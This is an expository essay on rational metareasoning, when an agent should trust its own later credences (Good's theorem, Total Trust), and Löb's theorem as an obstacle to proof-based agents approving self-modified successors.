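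Skyrms also writes, "If you know where you're going, you're already there," meaning that an agent that satisfies credence reflection can't be certain of a conclusion it has yet to reach.

### When to stop thinking

Real thinking uses time and energy. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of rational metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to perform. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes as the expected increase in the agent's utility from a computation, minus a penalty for the resources it uses. In terms of the curve V, this is the average height of V after the computation, minus its present height, minus the penalty. If the penalty for an hour of thought is 0.2, its value in the digit example is 0.375 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.175, so the agent should think.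 When no available computation has positive value, the agent should stop and act.

An agent that looks only one step ahead will sometimes stop too soon. Suppose the first half-hour of the calculation would bring its credence to 0.58 or 0.42, and the second half-hour would bring it to 0.9 or 0.1. Both 0.58 and 0.42 are below 0.6, so the first half-hour can't change the agent's decision and seems to lose 0.1 for nothing. An agent that assesses that half-hour in isolation will never start, and will miss out on 0.175. *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this by defining the value of a computation as what the agent gains by performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

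Language models often reason in writing before they answer. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) measured how much further reasoning helps by interrupting models partway through, making them answer, and comparing those answers with the ones they gave after finishing. The expected gain from continuing fell sharply as the model's confidence rose, which is consistent with confident models rarely changing their answers.

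*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) shows why a forecast of whether the final answer will be right isn't enough to decide when to stop thinking. A model that has a 50% chance of finishing with the right answer should stop if its current answer is 75% likely to be right, and continue if its current answer is 25% likely to be right. The forecast also won't drift downwards when further thinking is harmful, because an accurate forecast already accounts for the effects of the remaining thinking.

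They then took a small model working on mathematics problems and found 379 places where it already had the correct answer. Continuing from these places lowered its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, though at 348 of them it kept the correct answer in all four sampled continuations. This drop doesn't measure the value of thinking in general, because someone who already has the right answer can only lose it, and even an ideal reasoner who is unsure will abandon some correct answers while fixing wrong ones. A better guide is the gain from a perfect stopping rule, one that knows the right answers and stops each attempt at the best moment. Such a rule would have raised the small model's accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points but cut the amount of text generated by 39%, so the main reason to stop this model early is to save computation.

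Thinking can go on too long even when it is free. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and always put off its decision. If it applies Good's theorem at every step, it will never act. The theorem compares deciding now with looking and then deciding, but an agent that always looks again never decides. So an agent should assess its whole strategy for deliberating, including the chance that it never reaches a decision. Skyrms suggests, among other things, a time limit with a default choice.

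### Thinking about whether to think

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so an agent could first calculate whether that calculation is worth doing, and so on. If the agent had to justify every computation with an earlier one, it could never begin.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) observes that some metareasoning can be better than either none or a complete analysis. This is surely right, but it doesn't tell the agent how much metareasoning to do. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* addresses this problem by optimizing the agent's program instead of each decision. It uses Russell and Wefald's definition, under which an agent is boundedly optimal if its program is the best one that its hardware can run in its environment. Such a program doesn't have to work out whether each computation is worthwhile. For instance, a chess program might think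 for longer whenever its two best moves look about equally good. This rule will waste time in some positions, but it can still belong to the best program overall if a more careful rule would use up too much time deciding how long to think.

Somebody still has to find the program, which also takes thought, but a designer can do this once and use the result for thousands of decisions. Russell and Wefald likewise proposed working out parts of the metareasoning in advance, so that a running system could estimate the effects of individual computations with little extra work. The regress then ends in a rule that the agent follows without checking it, at least for the moment. An agent that can rewrite itself could reconsider the rule at any time, but it would then take on the designer's task, with the same limits on how much thinking it could do.

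### When looking or thinking does harm

The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" before going through the theorem's presuppositions. The conclusion is false as a claim about all evidence, because the presuppositions often fail.

Other people may react to what the agent learns, or just to seeing it try to learn. Suppose the bet on the digit were more generous, so that the agent wins 1 if the digit is even and loses only 0.5 if it is odd. The agent would accept without calculating the digit and expect to gain 0.25. But if the other party will withdraw the offer on seeing the agent start to calculate, even an effortless calculation loses the agent that expected gain, because it can no longer take the bet. Software agents face a related problem when they operate a computer. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) notes that a tool may both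 return information and carry out actions, so consulting it isn't purely thinking.

The theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which evaluates each act by what the agent would expect on learning that it will perform that act. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a good predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. If it is offered a free look inside the opaque box first, it refuses. After looking, its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents, so it would take both boxes whatever it saw. It knows this in advance, and it regards taking both boxes as evidence that the opaque box is empty. Good's theorem still holds under causal decision theory,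 which considers only what an act would bring about.

Causal decision theorists have a different problem, because deliberating can produce evidence. In another example from Skyrms, a demon who is good at predicting choices puts $1,000 in box A if she expects the agent to take B, and $1,100 in box B if she expects it to take A. The more the agent leans towards one box, the more confident it becomes that the money is in the other. If the demon also boils anyone who chooses at random, the agent may never make up its mind, and it would do better to pick a box straight away.

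The most important exception for self-trust is when the agent expects its own thinking to be biased. Skyrms's condition rules out any way of deliberating that the agent has designed to produce good news. A known bias does harm when the successor will act on its beliefs without correcting them. Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to distort his beliefs, so he arranges not to hear it, and not to be able to act on it if he does. He needs the second precaution only because he can't count on himself to correct for the song's effect. An agent that knew its calculation was random could ignore the result and decline the bet, which would bring the value of the hour from −0.125 back to 0.

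Researchers can test for this kind of bias in language models, because they can follow a model's reasoning as it is written. A reasoner violates the expectation rule if it can tell from its starting credence which way that credence will move. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether starting credences predict later changes. Six models reasoned about forecasting questions, disputed questions of value, and whether a conference would accept a paper, each under three different instructions. A second model read the reasoning and assigned a probability after every step. The researchers then measured how strongly the change in credence depended on the credence before it, which should give a slope of zero if the changes are unpredictable. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, meaning that higher credences tended to move further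 up, or less far down, than lower ones. The slope averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the conference papers and 0.103 for questions of value. With a slope of 0.1, the change at each step from a credence of 0.8 is on average 0.05 higher than the change from a credence of 0.3. In forecasting, set-ups with larger slopes were less accurate.

Random measurement error doesn't explain these results. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that noisy estimates of credence make a rational reasoner appear to overreact, which produces a negative slope. Excessive initial caution is harder to rule out. A reasoner that starts out too cautious should raise its high credences and lower its low ones, and it doesn't violate the expectation rule because it doesn't know it is too cautious. But such reasoning should improve accuracy, and larger slopes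 went with worse forecasts. A more serious doubt is whether He and colleagues measured the first model's credences at all, since the second model gave its own assessment after reading each step. If the first model had settled on a conclusion at the start and then written a one-sided case for it, the second model's credence would drift while the first model's stayed the same.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by reading the probabilities directly from the model, although they studied repeated answers instead of reasoning. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. When they started by showing the model five answers it had given independently, most of the early drift disappeared.

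## Deferring without copying: trust in a self that doubts itself

Skyrms's argument for thinking longer relied on credence reflection, but a later self that doubts itself can't satisfy that principle. It may be unable to tell exactly how confident it is, or it may know its credences but be unsure whether its evidence supports them. Philosophers use "expert" for any source of credences that an agent might defer to, including its later self. An expert is modest if it is unsure whether its credences are the ones to defer to.

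Modesty is often reasonable. Dorst imagines that you and a colleague judge which of two spoons is longer, and you know that you both have the same evidence. You are confident that the top one is longer, but she isn't. Most philosophers think that you should become less confident. That makes sense only if you weren't certain that the evidence supported your confidence, because otherwise you would conclude that she had misjudged it and could ignore her. A machine that runs a calculation twice and gets two answers should doubt itself for the same reason.

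### Why a modest expert can't be copied

Let ρ be one complete set of credences that the expert might have. Credence reflection then requires

P(A | Q = ρ) = ρ(A)

for every claim A. One such claim is "Q = ρ" itself, that the expert's credences are ρ. Given that Q = ρ, you are certain that Q = ρ. But a modest expert with credences ρ is not certain of this, so ρ(Q = ρ) is less than 1. You can't adopt all of its credences without breaking the laws of probability.

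In Dorst's example, you know that either you or Imani is the better judge of some evidence. You are 50% confident that it is Imani, and she is certain that it is her. Credence reflection requires you to be 50% confident that it is Imani, given that the better judge is 50% confident of this. But only you have that credence, so under this condition the better judge must be you, and your credence that it is Imani should be 0. The condition contains information that the better judge didn't have when forming that credence.

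### A repair that permits too much

Several philosophers, including David Lewis and Elga, have proposed a weaker principle, New Reflection:

P(A | Q = ρ) = ρ(A | Q = ρ)

Under New Reflection, when you learn an expert's credences, you should adopt the ones the expert would have after learning them too. Similarly, Elga advises that if a weather forecaster doesn't know you have seeded the clouds, you should adopt the forecast they would make if they knew. If the expert is already certain of its own credences, learning them tells it nothing new, and New Reflection reduces to credence reflection.

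*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein et al., 2021) shows that New Reflection is too weak. Suppose that exactly one of a and b is true, and your credence in each is 0.5. The expert always has a credence of 0.2 in whichever is true. If you learn that its credence in a is 0.2, you can infer that a is true. The expert would infer this too if it learned the same fact about itself, so New Reflection holds. Yet the expert will lose every even-odds bet it makes on a or b. New Reflection restricts only what the expert would believe after learning its own credences, but a successor will normally act on the credences it has before learning this.

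Checking the average doesn't expose this anti-expert either, because its expected credence in a is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as yours.

### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert when, for any decision, you would be at least as happy to have someone pursue your goals using the expert's credences as to decide yourself using your present ones. They call this valuing the expert. The comparison is the same as in Good's theorem, except that a new set of credences replaces the new piece of evidence.

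Skyrms and Huttegger had already shown that if the expert is guaranteed to be certain of its own credences, you value it exactly when you satisfy credence reflection. An argument like Good's shows that reflection implies valuing. For the converse, suppose the expert's credence in A is 0.9 when Q = ρ, but yours, given that Q = ρ, is only 0.7. Someone offers to sell a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if A is true, but will cancel the sale unless Q = ρ. The expert buys the ticket when Q = ρ, and you would rather it didn't, so you don't value the expert.

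Valuing a modest expert requires less. Suppose an agent has written a long proof and has a credence of 0.5 that it is correct. After the agent rereads the proof tomorrow, that credence will be 0.9 if the proof is correct and 0.2 if it contains an error. The agent will remember all this tomorrow but won't be able to tell exactly how confident it is. If it could tell that its credence was 0.9, it would become certain that the proof was correct. The numbers are artificial, since most people can tell 0.9 from 0.2, but smaller differences are hard to detect.

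Credence reflection fails here. The agent's credence in *a* should be 1 now, given that its later credence in *a* will be 0.9. It should still be willing to let its later self decide, because the later self will always pick the winning side of an even-odds bet on the proof.

### Trusting across a threshold

A condition on credences that tells us when an agent values an expert would save us from checking every possible decision. Dorst's first proposal was that the agent's credence in a claim should be at least t, given that the expert's is at least t. Learning that the expert's credence is exactly 0.5 can count against a claim, as it did with Imani, but learning that it is at least 0.5 should only count in favour. An expert that learned this about itself would therefore still have a credence of at least 0.5.

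Dorst conjectured that a version of this principle that also covers conditional credences was equivalent to valuing the expert. A computer search found a counterexample with three possible worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Expert's credences in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Expert's credences in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
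| Expert's credences in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Payoff of a bet | 29 | −3 | −13 |

You satisfy the principle for every claim about these three worlds. But the expert will accept the bet in each of them, expecting to gain 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, while you expect to lose 0.26.

The solution is to apply the threshold to estimates of every quantity, including the payoffs of bets. Writing E_P(X) for your estimate of a quantity X and E_Q(X) for the expert's, Total Trust requires

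E_P(X | E_Q(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. It follows that if the expert's estimate is at most t, yours should be at most t as well. Total Trust fails in the three-world case because the expert's estimate of the bet is always at least 0.3. Learning this tells you nothing, and your estimate stays at −0.26.

The agent rereading its proof does satisfy Total Trust. For any quantity that is larger if the proof is correct, the later self's estimate will also be higher if the proof is correct. If both possible estimates are at least t, the agent learns nothing from finding out that the estimate is at least t. But its present estimate is already above t, because it gives the better case a weight of 0.5, while the lower of the two later estimates gives it only 0.2. If only the higher estimate reaches t, the agent learns that the proof is correct. Its new estimate is then the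 quantity's full value in that case, which is more than the later self's estimate and so more than t. The same reasoning works for quantities that are larger if the proof is flawed.

The next table compares this later self with the anti-expert. In both cases, your present credence in a is 0.5.

| | Later self rereading the proof | Anti-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Its credence in a if a is true | 0.9 | 0.2 |
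| Its credence in a if b is true | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Its expected credence in a | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Credence reflection | Fails | Fails |
| New Reflection | Holds | Holds |
| Total Trust | Holds | Fails |

A bookie can still make a sure profit from the agent with the proof. Tomorrow the bookie sells the agent a ticket that pays $1 if the proof is correct, at whatever price the agent then considers fair. If the proof is correct, the agent pays 90 cents and gains 10. If it is flawed, the agent pays 20 cents and loses them. If the agent also bets 15 cents today, at even odds, that the proof is flawed, it ends up 5 cents poorer either way. Dorst and colleagues point out that this works only because the price depends on what the agent will believe. A bookie who has to fix the terms of every bet in advance can't guarantee a loss for an agent that values its later credences. They are inclined to think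 that Dutch books with variable prices don't show irrationality. This seems right here, since the agent loses money only by dealing with someone who knows its credences better than it does.

### Why Total Trust and delegation are equivalent

Dorst and colleagues prove that you value an expert exactly when you totally trust it. To see why valuing an expert requires Total Trust, suppose Total Trust fails because you would estimate X at 8 on learning that the expert's estimate is at least 10. Suppose also that the expert can choose for you between X and a fixed payment just below 10, but above any estimate under 10 that the expert might have. The expert will choose X exactly when its estimate is at least 10. You expect only 8 from X in those cases, so you would rather take the fixed payment yourself than let the expert choose.

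For the other half, suppose you totally trust the expert, but in some decision you expect to do better by picking an option yourself than by delegating. Then in at least one possible world the expert must also expect that option to do better than delegating, because if its estimate of the gain were never positive, yours couldn't be positive either. The expert can expect this only because it is modest, so it isn't sure that delegating to "the expert" means getting its own choice.

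In that world, the expert expects to gain at least as much by always taking its own favourite option. Let g be the largest such expected gain in any world, and O the expert's favourite option in the world where it occurs. Wherever the expert expects to gain at least g from O, O must be its favourite, because otherwise it would expect to gain more than g from its favourite. (The full proof deals with ties.) But where O is the expert's favourite, delegating gets you O anyway, so the real gain is zero. Your estimate of the gain, given that the expert's is at least g, should therefore be zero, which contradicts Total Trust.

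### More accurate on every proper score

Valuing an expert is also equivalent to expecting its estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every proper scoring rule. Huttegger's accuracy argument uses these rules, under which you always expect your own estimate to score better than any other fixed number. Choosing an estimate can be a decision with accuracy as the payoff, and an expert making that decision will choose its own estimate. If you would let the expert make every decision, you would let it make this one, so you must expect its estimate to score at least as well as yours.

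The converse holds because proper rules can penalize some errors much more heavily than others. If Total Trust fails for a quantity over some range of thresholds, Dorst and colleagues can construct a proper rule that gives nearly all its weight to errors in that range, and you will expect a lower penalty than the expert's. For the bet in the three-world case, they use a rule that penalizes an estimate most for being on the wrong side of zero. Under this rule, your expected penalty is 1.082 and the expert's is 1.107.

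Expecting your future credences to be more accurate on average, by one scoring rule, doesn't justify leaving every decision to your future self. Suppose your credence that a program has a bug is 0.2. Tomorrow you'll be certain of the bug if there is one and 40% confident of it if there isn't. (This simplifies an example in *Deference Done Better*.) Scored by squared distance from the truth, today's credence has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Tomorrow's has one of 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.128, so you expect to be more accurate tomorrow. But whether or not there is a bug, tomorrow you would pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is one, and today you think that ticket is worth 20 cents.

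These results concern estimates of one quantity at a time. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends them to rules that score all of an expert's estimates together.

### Which experts deserve it

An expert can deserve Total Trust only if its credences have a certain structure. For each set of credences the expert might have, consider the informed version, meaning what the expert would believe on learning that those credences are the ones to defer to. Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when two conditions hold:

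- Each possible set of credences is a weighted average of its own informed version and the other sets that it treats as possible.
- Your own credences are a weighted average of the possible sets.

In the proof example, the later self's credence in a is 0.9 or 0.2. The informed version of 0.9 is 1, because learning that this is the right credence would reveal that the proof is correct. 0.9 is a weighted average of 1 and 0.2, with weights 7/8 and 1/8. Similarly, 0.2 is a weighted average of 0 and 0.9, with weights 7/9 and 2/9. The agent's present credence of 0.5 lies between 0.2 and 0.9, so both conditions hold. The anti-expert fails the first condition. When a is true, its credence in a is 0.2, but the informed version is 1 and the alternative is 0.8, and any average of those is at least 0.8.

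The second condition can fail even for a good expert. If the agent's present credence in its proof were 0.95, the agent shouldn't let its later self decide whether to pay 92 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the proof is correct. The later self would refuse in either case, but the agent now thinks the ticket is worth buying.

Dorst and colleagues suggest thinking of the informed version as the hunch of someone who reasoned well but hasn't yet allowed for the possibility that they reasoned badly. The first condition requires this person's final opinion to lie between that hunch and the opinions of people who did reason badly. Credence reflection permits only the two extremes, sticking to the hunch completely or giving it no weight. Total Trust permits anything in between, so it leaves open how much a successor should doubt itself.

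Total trust does rule out some kinds of doubt. Nobody can totally trust an expert that is certain of a claim but not certain that it is certain. With three or more possibilities, small differences in credence can matter too. Suppose that in world 1 the expert's credences in worlds 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and that in world 3 they are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. In world 2, it could have credences of 5/16, 8/16 and 3/16 and still deserve trust. If it had 6/16, 8/16 and 2/16 instead, it would favour world 1 over world 3 by three to one. Its credences in the other two worlds favour world 1 by at most two to one, and if it were informed that it was in world 2, it would give worlds 1 and 3 zero credence. No average of these can produce a ratio of three to one, so no agent that considers all three worlds possible could totally trust this expert, even though only 1/16 of its credence in world 2 has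 moved from world 3 to world 1.

### Trust about one question

We usually trust people about some things and not others. For example, Dorst and colleagues note that we might trust our future self about how busy we will be next month, but not about how hard we should work today. Local trust applies the threshold condition, in both its "at least" and "at most" forms, only to quantities that depend on the answer to a particular question.

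The forum post *Local Trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, whose forecasts of rain are always 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%:

| Alice's credence in rain | How often | Your credence on learning it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing her forecast, you think there is a 40% chance of rain. If you learn that she is 75% confident, you should move to 70%, so credence reflection fails. But if you learn only that she is at least 75% confident, your credence should be exactly 75%, because that condition also covers the days when she is certain. Your credence also meets the other thresholds, so you totally trust her about rain.

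You would also let Alice bet for you. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 72 cents. At your present credence, you wouldn't buy it. Alice buys it when her credence is 75% or 100%. In the first case you expect to lose 2 cents, and in the second you gain 28 cents. Weighted by the probability of each case, her policy is worth 1/15 × 28 − 1/3 × 2 = 1.2 cents to you. Hearing her forecast and buying only when she is certain would be worth more, about 1.9 cents. So Alice's credence is better than your present one, and your credence after hearing her forecast is better than both.

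None of this requires Alice to be modest; she may be completely certain of her own credences. Even then, you wouldn't defer to her on every bet. Because she could be certain, a commenter on the post saw no exceptions, and so couldn't see what was local about the example. But suppose the seller will cancel the 72-cent sale unless Alice's credence is exactly 75%. She would accept this bet, and you would want to stop her. Its payoff depends on her forecast as well as on the rain, so local trust about rain doesn't cover it. Full Total Trust does, which is why it brings back credence reflection for an expert that is certain of its own credences.

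The equivalence between Total Trust and expected accuracy holds for single quantities, so it carries over to local trust. The equivalence with delegation is less settled. Dorst and colleagues proved that if you are willing to delegate every decision about a question to an expert, you totally trust the expert about it, but they only conjectured the converse.

### A successor with doubts

The agent from the earlier example has a credence of 0.5 that a distant digit of pi is even, and it can bet on "even" to win 1 unit or lose 1.5. Suppose that after an hour's calculation, its credence will be 0.9 if the digit is even and 0.2 if it is odd, but it won't be able to tell exactly how confident it is. This successor will accept the bet exactly when it would win, so its doubts don't make it any less useful for this bet. Ignoring the resources used in the calculation, the hour is worth 0.5 units to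 the predecessor. When the successor accepts, it will expect to gain only 0.75 units, although the predecessor can already see that it will gain 1.

The successor's doubts about itself would matter if the bet required a credence of 0.95, because it would then decline even when the digit was even. Delegating would be no worse than deciding now, but the predecessor would prefer a successor that treated 0.9 as certainty. So Total Trust does not amount to decision-based trust, which requires the predecessor not to want to modify its successor. Valuing a successor only means preferring its credences to the predecessor's current ones, and a modified successor might be better than either.

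Total Trust also affects which belief changes can count as learning. Huttegger and Skyrms used credence reflection as the test, so a change that left an agent unsure of its own credences could never pass. Dorst and colleagues think such a change can be learning, and that the test should be whether the earlier self values the later credences. This is a better test for real agents, which rarely know their own credences exactly. It still excludes Joe's forgetting what he had for breakfast. He is certain now that he had sushi, and learning that his later credence will be at most 0.1 shouldn't lower his current credence to 0.1.

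### Infinite cases and different goals

Total Trust and valuing an expert are provably equivalent when there are finitely many possibilities. In *Deference and Infinite Frames*, Weatherson (2026) shows that neither implies the other when there are infinitely many.

In one of his cases, someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. If this takes n flips, the expert learns only that it took at least n. The agent can choose among infinitely many bets, where bet i pays 2^i if there are more than i flips and nothing otherwise. Bet n is one of the best options by the expert's credences, because the chance of winning falls just as fast as the prize grows. But bet n pays nothing when there are exactly n flips, so an expert that always chooses this way never wins. The agent totally trusts this expert, yet would do better by picking any one bet and sticking to it.

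In the other case, the expert learns that the coin took at most n flips. You value this expert as long as there are finitely many options. Total Trust still fails because of what the expert would believe if the coin never landed tails, an event with probability zero.

Neither case is a serious threat. The first needs unlimited prizes, which cause trouble throughout decision theory, and the second depends on something that is practically certain not to happen. Weatherson agrees that models with unbounded payoffs are less useful, but argues that we can't dismiss infinite models just because people are finite. It is simpler to model a scientist as using a normal distribution than as using a particular finite approximation to it. The equivalence needs a new proof for models like that.

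Like Huttegger's accuracy argument, the theory doesn't cover logical uncertainty. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors, which has a similar threshold form, does.

A more practical limit is that whoever uses the expert's credences has to share your goals. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They prove that if you would delegate every decision to an agent that may have different goals, then learning its beliefs and goals must lead you to agree with its preferences between acts. Delegating only some decisions requires much less. For example, many people reasonably let a financial adviser invest their money, despite fees they would rather not pay. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals, so it doesn't cover a successor that both doubts itself and has different goals.

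## Why an agent that relies on proof cannot vouch for its own proofs

A correct proof from true axioms guarantees that its conclusion is true, whereas a credence can be too high or too low. An agent that acts only on mathematical proof could therefore try to trust its successor after checking only that the successor will also act on nothing but proofs. To do this, it has to assume that whatever the successor proves is true, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s limits when a theory can support that assumption.

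### How arithmetic can describe its own proofs

A formal theory consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, specified exactly enough that a computer can check whether a string of symbols is a correct proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and induction for whole numbers.

PA can express only claims about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to give every formula and proof its own code number. "This is a correct proof of that sentence" then becomes a claim about two numbers, like "this number divides that one". So for every sentence A of arithmetic, there is a sentence □A, which means that some number encodes a PA proof of A.

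*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes □A from the statement that PA proves A. □A is a sentence in the language of arithmetic, so it can appear in the middle of a PA proof, whereas "PA proves A" is a statement we make about PA from outside.

Soundness reflection for PA consists of all sentences of the form □A → A, where the arrow means "if … then". Mathematicians generally accept them all, because they think PA's axioms are true and its rules never lead from truth to falsehood. But an agent that reasons in PA can use only the ones that PA proves.

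### Löb's theorem

In 1931 Gödel constructed a sentence that states its own unprovability. PA can't prove it, so it is true. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence B that states its own provability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb answered him three years later with a general result:

If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

PA proves that Henkin's sentence B is equivalent to □B, so it proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

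The theorem is more troubling when A is an ordinary claim. Suppose an agent that reasons in PA wants to be sure, before calculating the 87,653rd digit of pi, that whatever PA proves about that digit will be correct. It needs ten assurances, one for each possible digit: if PA proves that the digit is 0, then it is 0, and so on up to 9. If PA could prove all ten, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that the digit is 0, that it is 1, and so on up to 9. If PA is consistent, it can prove only the assurance for the actual digit, and only because it can prove what that digit is.

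Löb's proof relies on three conditions that PA satisfies:

- Condition 1: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A. Given an actual proof, PA can confirm by calculation that it is correct.
- Condition 2: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
- Condition 3: PA proves □A → □□A. This is condition 1 again, but now as something PA can prove.

It also uses Gödel's technique for writing sentences that refer to themselves. For any A, there is a sentence L that PA proves to be equivalent to □L → A. In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then A".

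Now suppose that PA proves □A → A. Then it also proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → A), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → A)), from line 1 by condition 1.
3. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 2 by using condition 2 twice.
4. □L → □□L, by condition 3.
5. □L → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → A, from line 5 and the assumption that □A → A.
7. L, because line 6 is equivalent to L.
8. □L, from line 7 by condition 1.
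9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

Only line 6 uses the assumption. Lines 1 to 5 hold for every A, including false ones, so PA always proves that if L is provable then A is too. This is harmless as long as PA can't infer A from "A is provable".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we let A be the sentence 0 = 1. PA proves that 0 = 1 is false, so □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to the claim that PA does not prove 0 = 1, or that PA is consistent. If PA proves this claim, it also proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. The same holds for any consistent theory that includes PA and has axioms a computer can list.

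A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. But a predecessor needs □A → A (if A is provable, then A is true) as a step in its planning, not as evidence for its theory.

The same difficulty arises outside arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads □A as "the agent believes A" and finds that the same proof works for any agent that can consider self-referential sentences and whose beliefs satisfy the three conditions. The most widely used logics of knowledge and belief satisfy them, and the standard logic of belief also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent therefore believes that it never believes a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem it then believes one. Ahrenbach concludes that logicians should drop one of the axioms.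 People are in less danger because condition 2 requires an agent to believe everything that follows from its beliefs, which nobody does, but a program that reasons in PA satisfies the conditions exactly.

### An agent that acts only on proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) wanted a model of agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In the simplest version, two agents share a goal G and a theory T, which is Peano arithmetic (PA) plus whatever is needed to describe the agents and their surroundings. Each agent takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action will achieve G.

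The predecessor is considering whether to switch on its successor and let it handle everything from then on. This is an action like any other, so the predecessor needs a proof that it will achieve G. The natural argument, with □ now standing for provability in T, goes like this:

1. If I switch the successor on, it will take some action.
2. It takes an action b only if it has proved in T that taking b will achieve G.
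3. So it will take some action b for which □(if it takes b, then G).
4. So it will take some action b for which it is true that if it takes b, then G.
5. So G.

The predecessor can get the first two lines by reading the successor's code. Line 3 follows from them, and line 5 follows from line 4. The problem is the step from line 3 to line 4, which infers that a statement is true because the successor proved it. That step is soundness reflection for T, and by Löb's theorem T can prove it for a particular action only if T already proves that the action will achieve G.

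Suppose the successor can press a green button, press a blue button or blow up the laboratory, and that either button achieves G but an explosion doesn't. The predecessor may be able to prove directly that the buttons work. To complete the argument, it must also prove in T that if T proves that blowing up the laboratory will achieve G, then blowing it up will achieve G. T can prove this only if it proves that blowing up the laboratory will achieve G, which is the proof the successor needs before it blows up the laboratory. So if T could prove that no false theorem would lead the successor to blow up the laboratory, the successor would have the proof it needs to do so.

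The Löbian obstacle is that an agent that relies on proof can't approve a successor merely because the successor relies on the same proofs. The agent can't approve a successor with a stronger theory on that basis either, because a proof that everything the stronger theory proves is true would also cover everything the agent's own theory, T, proves.

The argument has to refer to "some action b" because, by Vinge's principle, the predecessor usually can't tell which action a more capable successor will choose. Yudkowsky makes it a rule throughout the theory that agents should refer to a successor's actions only through quantified phrases such as "some action" and "every action". If the predecessor knew that the successor would press the green button, it could look for its own proof that the green button works, and the successor's proof wouldn't matter.

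In an overview announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post *New report*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares consider it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They chose proof because it was the best formal model they had of abstract reasoning about a successor.

### Checking every line

Löb's theorem causes trouble even when the second agent never acts. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory. The assistant reports that it has proved A, a sentence that would allow the machine to act. The machine now knows □A (that A is provable), but it can't conclude A from this, so it has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows that every line will be correct.

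The machine can have the same trouble with its own proofs. A proof that A is provable may be short even when the proof of A itself is astronomically long. The machine can then prove that it could prove A, given enough time, but it still can't act on A.

A small change to the rules fixes both cases by letting a proof of □A allow any action that a proof of A would allow. But this isn't enough when the machine needs a general statement. Let A(n) be the claim that the number n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in the machine's theory. The machine can prove that, for every n, A(n) is provable. If n doesn't encode such a proof, a calculation proves A(n). If n does encode one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But the machine can't prove that A(n) is true for every n, because that would prove its own theory consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules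 out.

### Successors that believe less

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper on self-improving AI systems, treats the Löbian obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor and accepts approximate trust over a limited period instead. This is right if the successor must use a theory as strong as its predecessor's, but a predecessor can fully approve a successor that uses a weaker theory.

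A simpler approach might be to give the agent the belief it lacks. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent must already believe in its own logic, at least informally, and can extend that belief to proofs it gets from others. It could then delegate proofs to subordinates with more computing power. A reply to the post objects that adding the belief just creates a new system, which trusts the old one but not itself. The reply is correct if the agent uses the new belief to decide what to do, because the belief is then part of the theory it acts on, but the new system is still useful.

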